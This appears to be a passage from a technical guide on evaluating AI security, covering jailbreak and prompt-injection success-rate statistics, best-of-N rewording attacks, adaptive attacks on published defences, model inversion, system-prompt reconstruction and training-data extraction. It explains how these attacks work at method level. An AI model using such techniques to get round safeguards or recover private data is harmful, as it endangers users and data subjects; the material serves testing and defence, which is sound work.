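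Someone or something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. For a stray word like "marmalade", a text search will do. For dangerous advice, the judge is a person or, since the replies run to thousands, another language model with a written rule. Model judges make mistakes in both directions. If a fraction $p$ of replies truly break the rule, and the judge misses a fraction $m$ of those and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, the measured rate is

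$$r = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful replies and flags 1% of harmless ones. If 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, it records 16 real successes and about 10 false ones. The measured success rate of 2.6% is close to the true 2%, but more than a third of the recorded successes are errors. That share grows as real successes become rarer, so judge error matters most for the best-defended models. OpenAI investigated why one version of GPT-5.2 had scored worse than its predecessor on jailbreaks and attributed some of the errors to the grader. The rest appeared to be a real decline.

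Counting a goal as met when any one attempt succeeds makes false alarms much worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one "success" against a model that never breaks a rule. A person should read every reply that determines whether a goal counts as met.

The judge also needs a rule for scoring the quality of a reply. Early jailbreak tests often counted any reply that didn't refuse as a success, even if it was nonsense. StrongReject (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a refusal zero and scores every other reply on how specific and convincing it is. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the score in multi-turn jailbreak tests depends on whether the reply could meaningfully help someone do harm. This comes closer to measuring the actual risk, but the judge needs more expertise, such as enough chemistry to recognise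 a wrong answer.

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on all these tests, so testers also count the harmless requests a model refuses. OpenAI plots the two measures together and reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

If attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them but also stops 1% of everything else. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that the company tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively and that they sometimes catch harmless requests; they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Help Net Security reports that the later Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing,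 and Anthropic considers its safeguards as robust as before. The drop in blocks alone can't show that the safeguards are as robust, because a filter that let more attacks through would also block fewer requests.

An agent's defence can appear secure because it blocks too much. The PromptGuard filter discards any email or document it flags, including any information the agent needed from it. In one test, it stopped slightly more attacks than a rival defence, but the agent completed the user's task only 16% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026).

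### The arithmetic of repetition

As with leaks, the chance that an attack with success rate $p$ works at least once in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

An attack that works one time in a thousand has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 3,000. That rate is close to safe against a person typing by hand, but a program that sends a request every second would succeed after about 17 minutes on average.

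The same formula limits what a clean result can establish. The highest success rate still compatible with $N$ failures in a row, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The limit is about 1% after 300 failures and 0.1% after 3,000. Each further tenfold reduction requires ten times as many attempts.

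These results assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts often are not. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so 300 copies of one prompt amount to little more than one attempt. Similarly, a fixed text filter that recognises a phrase will block it every time. The bound of 3/N also applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled, so 300 failed rewordings of one trick provide almost no evidence about whether a different trick would fail.

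Goals also differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt on 10% of goals and no chance on the rest. The average rate is 0.1%, so the formula predicts success on 63% of goals after 1,000 attempts, but the real figure is 10%. Using an average rate therefore overstates the threat when some goals are much harder than others. On the other hand, an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. Developers can also stop an attacker before all the attempts are made. Google, for example, looks for signs of deliberate misuse and acts against the accounts involved.

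Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repetition directly in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program took a forbidden request, made small random changes to the way it was written, sent it, and repeated this until a judge flagged a reply as harmful or the attempts ran out. It needed only black-box access. With up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, it succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Resending the request unchanged did much worse, so most of the gain came from the variation. (Researchers have since used the method to extract books.)

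Success rose smoothly with the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

where ASR is the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded after $N$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. A tester can therefore run a few hundred attempts and estimate what thousands would achieve. The curve also shows how uneven the requests were. Against GPT-4o, about half had given way after 100 attempts. If all had been equally hard, that would mean a chance of 0.7% per attempt, and 10,000 attempts would have broken every one. In fact 11% held out.

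Many of the successful prompts failed when the team sent them again, which suggests that random variation had succeeded by luck more often than it had found a dependable method. This unreliability does little to hinder an attacker who needs the forbidden answer only once. It matters more in an attack on an agent, which may read a planted email a single time.

Both models are now old, and the percentages do not describe current models, but the lesson about reporting still applies. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI now plots the result against the number of attempts the attacker is allowed. With $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

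### When the attacker can adapt

The main problem with a fixed set of attacks is that they were written before the defence, and running more attempts from the set does not solve this. A developer can tune a filter, sometimes unintentionally, to stop every attack in the set. A later attacker can still study the filter and write a new attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks designed for each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks came from automated search, models trained to attack, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers who ran the original tests had measured resistance to known attacks and taken it for resistance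 in general.

The defences ranged from special training to filters and carefully worded system prompts, so the team is unlikely to have just picked one weak idea. But the attackers had many attempts and knew the defences well. A real service can hide its design and suspend accounts, so the 90% figure is a better guide to what a determined expert could achieve than to what the average user would. OWASP similarly holds that resistance to rewording deters casual attackers but shouldn't count for much where the harm would be severe, because tools that produce variations are easy to get.

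Adaptive testing can also mislead, because an automated attacker can generate thousands of successes that are all the same attack. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack programs against the same small model on 560 tasks. One succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks; the other succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. At its weakest, it obeyed the injection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

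On its own, a difference of eight tasks in 40 could be luck, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of four such comparisons. They attribute this to programs reusing a trick once they find one that works. Both programs had checks to enforce variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and one program passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a test was. The number of distinct techniques would be better, although someone has to decide what makes two techniques distinct.

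The researchers also built a defence that rewards the attack program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on a public test of everyday tasks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections, for about 250 tries each, broke up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Those tasks were a deliberate selection of known weak spots, so the gap mixes the effect of adaptation with that of difficulty. (Some designs try to avoid this race altogether by keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that gives instructions.)

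A fixed test set can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over older ones. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak test for Astra from prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models score worse on it, which OpenAI says is to be expected, but the gap overstates Astra's advantage because nobody had selected the prompts for working on Astra. OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training. This guards against Astra scoring well only because it had learned to resist one particular attacker, but the prompts were still chosen to defeat the earlier models.

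### Results from late 2026

Prompt injection figures with a stated number of attempts are now available for several developers' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the December results, which come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took the Claude figures from Anthropic's June 2026 system card.

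| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection by OpenAI's own automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21%, down from 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's contests | 15 per scenario | 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, indirect injection | Within 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
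| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker, indirect injection | Within 15 | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, open-weight) | Gray Swan's tracker, indirect injection | Within 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Fable 5 | Injection into coding tasks, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41%; Opus 4.8 2.09% | Digital Applied |

The two Astra figures differ by a factor of 40, but both can be right. They come from different attacks, and one is an average over single queries while the other counts a scenario as compromised if any of 15 attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

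It is unclear from Digital Applied's summary whether Claude Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts or the success rate per attempt. The first would make Fable 5 extremely resistant, but the second would mean that 200 independent attempts succeed at least once 56% of the time. Anthropic has also replaced Fable 5 twice since June. In the December tracker, Anthropic's models came close behind Google's.

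OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra is not directly comparable with Argon's 2.3% in Gray Swan's tracker, because OpenAI's figure covers a selection of attacks from contests held by April 2026, while the tracker was published in December. Comparisons within the tracker are fairer, and its range of 2.3% to 94.3% is far too wide for differences in scoring to explain. Gray Swan funds its public tests and controls what it publishes, but it also does private evaluations for AI labs. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's own model came last on injection, so there is no sign that the partnership biased the results in Nvidia's favor.

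Jailbreak results are harder to compare. OpenAI reports that, without the public product's filters, Astra refused at high rates on the fixed set and did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had found no jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe ones. Google's statements about Gemini 4 Argon are too vague to yield a rate: its red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", as quoted by thezvi, and it resisted injection attacks "in most test scenarios".

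The UK government's AI Security Institute measures jailbreaks by the effort they take. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, finding one took its experts about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Hours of expert work are a rough measure and depend on the experts, but they indicate how much effort a capable person would need to get through a defence that was new to them, which a success rate on a fixed list can't. Those models are at least a year old, and the institute's figures don't show how long Astra, Argon or Fable 5.2 would resist a jailbreak.

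## Model inversion: reconstructing hidden data from a model's outputs

Model inversion, unlike prompt injection, targets data that may never appear in a reply. Researchers first tried it before today's chatbots existed, on small statistical models, where each step is easy to follow.

### Inferring one missing fact

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is hard to dose. The right amount can differ tenfold between patients. Too little risks a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Part of the difference is genetic, so researchers have built models that predict a patient's dose from age, height, weight, race, other medicines and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. They often publish the model but keep the patients' records private. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, investigated whether someone could use such a model to infer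 a patient's genes.

Their attacker has the model, knows the patient's background and actual dose, and knows how common each variant is, which studies usually publish. The attacker fills in the missing gene with each possible variant in turn, runs the model, and checks how well the predicted dose fits the real one. If only the gene is missing, the best guess is

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v}\; p(v)\cdot \pi\big(y,\, f(v, x_K)\big)$$

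Here $v$ is a candidate variant, $p(v)$ is its frequency, $x_K$ stands for the known facts, and $f(v, x_K)$ is the dose the model predicts from them. The function $\pi(y, y')$ gives the probability that a patient needs dose $y$ when the model predicts $y'$. If other facts are missing too, the attacker adds up the scores for every combination of the missing values, weighting each score by how common that combination is.

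As an invented example, suppose a patient takes 26 mg a week and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg. The fit is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls as the prediction gets further from 26 mg.

| VKORC1 variant | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit | Share × fit | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | 0.14 | 0.05 | 9% |
| A/G | 34% | 34 mg | 0.61 | 0.21 | 37% |
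| A/A | 30% | 26 mg | 1.00 | 0.30 | 54% |

The attacker guesses A/A, although it is the least common variant. If only 5% of patients had A/A, 35% had A/G and 60% had G/G, the attacker would guess A/G from the same dose.

In the real data, always guessing the most common VKORC1 variant would be right for 36% of patients, and the attack was right for up to 58%. A model trained on the full records solely to predict the gene did only about 5 percentage points better. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which is right 75% of the time. The purpose-built model did no better, so a linear model probably can't capture how this gene relates to the other data.

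The formula assumes that a patient's attributes are unrelated, but height and weight, for example, are related. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) point out in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that an attacker who knows how the attributes are related should replace $p(v)$ with the variant's frequency among people who resemble the patient.

The attack also works on other kinds of model. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, applied it to decision trees, which classify people by a series of questions. Users had published the trees on BigML, a machine-learning service. One tree came from a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. With four queries per person, the attack labelled some of the 332 respondents as having cheated,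 and 86% of those labels were correct.

BigML also let users download the tree, with a count of the training records that had followed each branch. With those counts, everyone the attack labeled a cheater had admitted cheating, but it found only 21% of those who had, or about 12 people. On a survey of 16,127 people that asked about watching X-rated films, the attack with counts again produced no false positives, but it found fewer than 1% of those who had said yes. An average over all respondents would hide the risk to the few people the attack identifies with certainty, because it barely beats guessing for most people.

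### Climbing the confidence score

Trying every value is practical when a gene has three variants. The photographs that Fredrikson and colleagues used in 2015 had about 10,300 pixels, each with a brightness anywhere between 0 and 1. But face-recognition services commonly return a confidence score for each person they can identify, and an attacker who knows a person's name can search for an image that raises that person's score. The attack starts from a blank image $x_0$ and repeats

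$$c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{name}}(x), \qquad x_{i} = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla c(x_{i-1})$$

where $f_{\text{name}}(x)$ is the model's confidence that image $x$ shows the named person. The gradient $\nabla c$ lists how much the cost $c$ would change with each pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. If brightening a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the confidence from 0.300 to 0.302, the slope is 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the attack brightens that pixel by 0.02. It adjusts all the pixels at once and continues until the score stops improving.

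Fredrikson and colleagues tried model inversion on three face-recognition models trained on seven photographs each of 40 people. Reconstructing a face from the simplest model took 1.4 seconds. Paid online workers then used the reconstruction to try to pick the person out of five photographs, or to say that the person was absent. They were right 75% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Reconstructions from the two more complex models were blurrier, and workers were right less often, though still at least twice as often as chance.

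The photographs of the target in these line-ups came from outside the training data, so the attack had recovered what the person looked like, not necessarily a particular training photograph.

Computing the gradient directly requires the model's weights. An attacker who can only send images and read the scores has to estimate it by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. The attack took about a minute against the simplest model, but would have taken 50 to 80 days against the others. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped it from producing a recognisable face. Anyone with the weights could still invert the model, so an outside tester who sees the attack fail might wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

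### A leak about a person or a fact about people

People with two copies of VKORC1's A variant tend to need less warfarin. Anyone who knows this can make a good guess at the genes of a patient on a low dose, even if the patient never took part in a study. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, that an attacker who does this with a model has learned some pharmacology from it but nothing from the patient's record. The *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* (Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang, 2022) lists the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning.

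To separate the two, a tester can train the model twice, with and without the record, and attack both versions:

$$\text{leak}(r) = \Pr[\text{success on } r \mid \text{trained with } r] - \Pr[\text{success on } r \mid \text{trained without } r]$$

If the attack succeeds equally often against a model trained with a person's record and one trained without it, it exploits a fact about the population. If it succeeds more often against the model trained with the record, the extra successes reflect a leak about that person.

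Training a model twice for every record takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually compare people in the training data with similar people left out of it. In the warfarin study, the attack was 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data (4 according to the paper's introduction). This small difference persisted on average when Fredrikson and colleagues divided the patients 100 different ways. So roughly 3 of the 22 points by which the attack beat guessing came from the patients' own records, and the attacker would have gained the rest against someone whose record wasn't in the training data. McSherry's objection therefore applies to most of the warfarin result, but not all.

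It has less force against the decision trees, where the attack was much more precise for people whose answers were in the training data. The paper's figures for this gap are hard to reconcile, with a 593-fold improvement in one passage and one of up to 70% in another, but both show greater precision for those people. The gap is probably larger than for the linear regression because a big tree can have branches that only a few people followed, whereas a linear regression reduces thousands of patients to a short list of coefficients.

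Differential privacy turns the comparison into a guarantee. A randomised training procedure $K$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in at most one record, and any set of possible outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D_2) \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7.

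Fredrikson and colleagues trained warfarin models in this way by adding random noise. At $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less, the attack on VKORC1 no longer worked better for people in the training data than for others. It also worked little better than guessing for anyone, because the noise had obscured the relationship between gene and dose. That made the models worse at predicting doses. In simulated clinical trials, models with $\varepsilon$ of 5 or less raised the risk of death or other bad outcomes to up to 1.26 times the risk under ordinary fixed dosing. The attacker and the doctors needed largely the same information, as one would expect if McSherry is right.

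One can still reasonably argue that inferences from population facts can harm people. According to Jayaraman and Evans, the computer scientist Graham Cormode holds that a model creates a privacy risk if it allows more accurate inferences about someone, whether or not that person was in the training data. A patient whose diagnosis is revealed may not care whether it was inferred from population facts or leaked from the training data.

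Jayaraman and Evans tested how much an attacker gains from having access to the model. They compared attacks that use the model with imputation, a standard statistical method that fills in missing values from similar records. Each attacker tried to infer which patients in a large set of Texas hospital records were Hispanic, and the researchers scored each attacker's 100 most confident guesses.

| Similar records the attacker already has | Correct without the model | Correct with queries to the model | Correct with the model's weights |
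|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with many similar records gains almost nothing from the model, but one with few can double their success rate by using it. Training with differential privacy did not remove this advantage, because the advantage comes from what the model reveals about the population. In three of four tests on predicting gender, race or ethnicity in the same study, three earlier attacks, either published or adapted, did worse than always guessing the most common value.

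This experiment shows what the model adds to an attacker's knowledge, which matters to someone deciding whether to publish the model. It can't show that a particular training record leaked, because that requires comparing models trained with and without the record, or a good approximation of that comparison.

### Why text is harder than images

An attacker can improve a reconstructed image in tiny steps, because a slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel. Text doesn't allow such steps, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model does convert each token to a list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can adjust those numbers by following the gradient. But the result usually matches no real token, and replacing it with the nearest one can change the model's output completely.

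Trying every input becomes impossible as inputs get longer. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible inputs of ten tokens. An attacker also has to reconstruct text more precisely than a face, because a blurry face can still identify someone, but a phone number with one wrong digit no longer identifies its owner. And when many different prompts can produce the same short reply, an attacker can't tell from the reply alone which one the user typed.

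In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) get around the lack of intermediate steps between tokens by allowing mixtures of tokens during the search. Their method, SODA, starts with every token in the vocabulary weighted equally at each position. A position might later be 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". SODA runs the mixture through the model, compares the result with the target output, and uses the gradient to adjust the weights. At every step, it also picks the token with the most weight at each position and checks whether the resulting text reproduces the target output. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from random weights.

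When the attacker knows the output probabilities, SODA minimises

$$\Phi(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(p(\cdot \mid x' y_{<i}),\; p(\cdot \mid x\, y_{<i})\big)$$

where $x$ is the hidden input, $x'$ is a candidate, $y_{<i}$ is the output before position $i$, and $d$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The attacker doesn't know $x$ but has the probabilities it produced. A score of zero means that the candidate explains them perfectly, and in the team's tests such a candidate was always the true input.

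On a model with only 33 million parameters, SODA exactly recovered an average of 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens, about four times the rate of the best earlier method. The test used 1,000 inputs at each length, and recovery was 98.5% at five tokens but 13.6% at ten. On Qwen-2.5-3B, which is about 90 times larger, SODA recovered 42.4% of the five-token inputs and none of the ten-token ones. Ordinary language is easier to recover than random tokens. On children's stories like those in the small model's training data, the average rose to 95.7%, and with repeated restarts SODA recovered some natural inputs of up to 17 tokens.

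Most of this success depended on seeing probabilities. With 25 tokens of output text and no probabilities, SODA recovered 3.6% of the random inputs. For inputs of one to three tokens, seeing only the top score at each of 100 output positions raised the rate from 17% to 69%. Developers can make this attack much harder by returning only text, though this doesn't fully prevent it.

SODA also needs the model's weights, so Skapars and colleagues see it mainly as a tool for developers auditing their own models. It normally recovers a user's input. From 5,000 synthetic messages of 15 to 24 tokens, it recovered no complete message and 139 tokens of personal information, less than 1% of the total. It can recover something from the training data if someone has poisoned that data so that a secret phrase makes the model misbehave. The phrase is then an input that produces the bad behaviour, so SODA can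 search for it. It found six such phrases in a deliberately poisoned model.

### Recovering a prompt without the weights

John Morris and colleagues introduced a different approach in 2023, which Skapars and colleagues describe as the first black-box inversion of a language model. It does not meet the stricter definition of "black-box" used here, because the attacker must see the probabilities of possible next tokens. Two prompts may both make "Paris" the most likely next word, but the model will usually assign different probabilities to "Lyon", "the" and thousands of other tokens after each prompt. Morris and colleagues trained a second model on many pairs of probabilities and prompts to produce a likely prompt from a new set of probabilities. The method can recover a user's message or a system prompt, but it is not designed to recover training data.

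Later researchers trained similar models on the text of replies, so they didn't need probabilities. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, compared the two approaches on Llama 2 7B Chat. Across eight sets of user prompts, the probability-based method recovered 0.05% of the prompts exactly and the text-based method recovered 4%. GPT-4o, when shown four examples of replies with their prompts, also recovered about 4%. The poor result for the probability-based method is surprising, since Skapars and colleagues report that probabilities generally give better reconstructions. Each dataset provided only 15,000 training prompts, which may have been too few for that method.

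An attacker has more evidence to work with when reconstructing a system prompt, because the same prompt shapes every reply. The attacker asks a series of ordinary questions and never requests the prompt, so a refusal to disclose it offers no protection. In the same comparison, the text-based method used replies to eight questions per system prompt and recovered none of the 500 test prompts exactly. Its reconstructions had an average embedding similarity of 0.91 to the real prompts but scored only 21 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. A competitor might learn what a chatbot is supposed to do from such a reconstruction, but couldn't rely on it for the prompt's exact wording.

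Ye, Hu and colleagues improved on these methods by using the target model itself to turn its replies back into prompts. This requires access to the model's weights, which they argue is realistic because companies such as DeepSeek and Qwen publish the weights of models they also offer online.

### Embeddings, activations and gradients

Other forms of inversion use numbers that a chatbot's users never see. Embeddings are the easiest of these to steal in bulk, because search systems keep them in databases. An attacker with stolen embeddings and access to the program that made them can embed a large amount of text and train a model to turn embeddings back into text. The attacker then embeds each reconstruction and revises it until its embedding is close to the stolen one. This recovers passages from the stored documents, which may never have been in any model's training data.

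Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes an input. When several computers share the work of running one model, each handles some of the layers and sends its activations to the next, so an outsider who operates one of them can see activations without seeing the user's message. Skapars and colleagues cite work showing that different inputs produce different activations. They also cite SipIt, a method that uses this property to recover inputs exactly.

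Recovering a user's input from a model's activations is much easier than recovering it from a reply, because the attacker sees activations for every input token. In GPT-type models, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. An attacker with a copy of the layers that produced the activations can therefore find the first token by testing every possible token, keep it fixed and move on to the second. For a ten-token input to GPT-2, this takes at most about 500,000 trials, compared with about $10^{47}$ for testing every possible ten-token sequence.

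Training gradients, by contrast, can reveal training data. In federated learning, hospitals or phones train a shared model on their own records and send a central server only the gradients, which specify how the weights should change. But gradients depend on the records. For a linear model with weights $w$, trained on a single record $x$ with correct answer $y$,

$$\nabla_w (w \cdot x - y)^2 = 2(w \cdot x - y)\,x$$

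For a linear model trained with squared error, the gradient is the record multiplied by twice the prediction error. If the record is (3, 0, 5) and the prediction is too high by 1, the server receives (6, 0, 10), which reveals the proportions of the original. For more complex models, the attacker searches for a record that would produce the same gradient. Averaging gradients over many records makes this harder because the records' contributions mix. The attacker must also observe the training as it happens, so this attack can't be carried out on a finished chatbot through its chat window.

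### What a black-box tester can use

| Form of inversion | Access needed | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a missing attribute | Queries to a predictive model, known facts about the person and the model's error rates | One field of a record, often from population facts |
| Reconstructing a face | Weights, or queries that return precise confidence scores | The likeness of a person in the training data |
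| Prompt from probabilities | Next-token probabilities | A user's input or a hidden prompt |
| Prompt from replies | Text replies, plus example pairs of prompts and replies | An approximate user's input or hidden prompt |
| Exact input search (SODA) | Weights; output probabilities for good results | A short user's input |
| Embedding inversion | Stored embeddings and the program that made them | Stored documents |
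| Activation inversion | Activations and the layers that produced them | A user's input |
| Gradient inversion | Gradients sent during training, and the model | Training data |

A tester who can only send prompts to a chatbot and read its replies can use just one of the language-model methods in the table, which is recovering a prompt from replies. If the interface also returns probabilities, the tester can try Morris and colleagues' method. Both methods try to recover text from the context window, so neither can show that the model has memorised anything.

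A tester can also use probabilities to adapt the warfarin attack. The tester writes a sentence about a named person, fills in the private detail with each candidate value, and checks which version the model assigns the highest probability. The population objection fully applies, because a model may rank "Lisbon" as the most probable birthplace for someone with a Portuguese name even if its training data contained nothing about that person. The tester would therefore need to run the same sentence with similar names that can't have been in the training data.

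Black-box testers who want evidence of memorised text therefore rely on extraction.

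## How language models memorise text, and how prefixes recover it

Extraction is possible because of what pretraining optimises. For each passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in the training data, it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss,

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which falls as the tokens that actually came next become more probable. In ordinary prose, grammar and general knowledge do much of this work, and what a model learns from one sentence helps it predict others. But no rule predicts the digits of a phone number. The only way to reduce the loss on them is to make those digits more probable after those particular words, and a model that does this strongly enough has memorised the number. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, find it unsurprising that pretrained models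 sometimes emit training text, since their training objective asks for it.

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tracked how a small text-prediction network memorised one random number planted in a collection of financial news. The number's probability rose each time training reached it, then fluctuated while the network trained on other text. After a single pass through the data, the number was eight times as probable as another random number in the same format.

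Memorisation can happen before a network is overtrained, meaning trained past the point where its predictions on new text start to get worse. In a run designed to go past that point, memorisation peaked on the tenth pass through the training text, just when the network predicted new text best, and then stopped growing. Three standard remedies for overtraining failed to prevent extraction. The network was also too small to have stored all of its training text, which takes up 1.7 MB when compressed. Its weights were compressed to about 0.6 MB, and the planted number was still the most probable of all candidates.

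It is disputed whether a model then "contains" the text, though the measurements are the same either way. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) measures memorisation but disclaims any suggestion that the model holds a copy of its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, argue that text a model can reproduce must be encoded in its weights, because there is nowhere else for it to be. The Munich court took much the same view of song lyrics.

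### Planted strings and exposure

A planted random string is called a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. It solves a problem with natural text, which a model may be able to guess without having memorised it. The tester picks the canary at random from a large set of possible strings $R$, adds it to the training data and trains the model. The tester then ranks every string in $R$ by the probability the model assigns to it. The canary's exposure, measured in bits, is

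$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a nine-digit canary has an exposure of $\log_2 10^9 \approx 29.9$ bits if it ranks first and 19.9 bits if it ranks thousandth. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list needs. A number that was never in the training data would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit, so a result near 1 bit means the test found no memorisation.

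In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Ordinary use might never have revealed it. The most probable first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2, so a program that always picked the likeliest digit would have gone wrong immediately. A search that kept track of many partial numbers found a fully memorised canary in about 100,000 queries, where trying every number would have taken a billion. Across many models, the search always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. (The estimate extrapolates from a sample of candidates, which is why it can exceed 29.9.)

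The team also trained networks on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, which contained real credit card and social security numbers, and extracted three of the ten secrets they looked for. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on millions of users' emails, memorised much less. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits, meaning it was about 1,000 times as probable as a random phrase but still far from extractable. The team found no measurable memorisation of very rare canaries.

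Exposure scores from different tests are comparable only if the candidate sets are the same size. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small models for computer-security teams, planted 20 invented network identifiers, ten copies of each, among 3,000 real records. It ranked each identifier against 100 variants, so the highest possible score was 6.7 bits. An unmemorised identifier would still rank first about once in 101 tries. With 20 such identifiers, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets the top score by luck, so the average score across all 20 is a better guide than the highest. With a billion candidates, that chance would be negligible.

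Canaries can reveal memorisation too weak to show up in generated text, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses them for this reason. But only someone who controls the training can plant one. A canary also measures how a training procedure treats strings of a certain kind, not whether the model memorised a particular letter or novel.

### The standard prefix test

To test a real text, the tester needs a copy of it and good reason to think it was in the training data. The usual procedure has four steps:

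1. Take a passage of 100 tokens and split it into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
2. Give the model the prefix as its prompt.
3. Have it generate 50 tokens, choosing the most probable token each time. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same output on every run.
4. Compare the output with the real suffix. If all 50 tokens match, the passage counts as extracted.

Fifty tokens is roughly 25 to 40 words, enough to make a chance match unlikely for distinctive text. The tester repeats the procedure on a large sample of passages and reports the share extracted. In *Gemma* (2024), the report on an earlier version of Google's open models, the developers sampled 10,000 documents from each part of the training data and used the first 50 tokens of each as the prefix.

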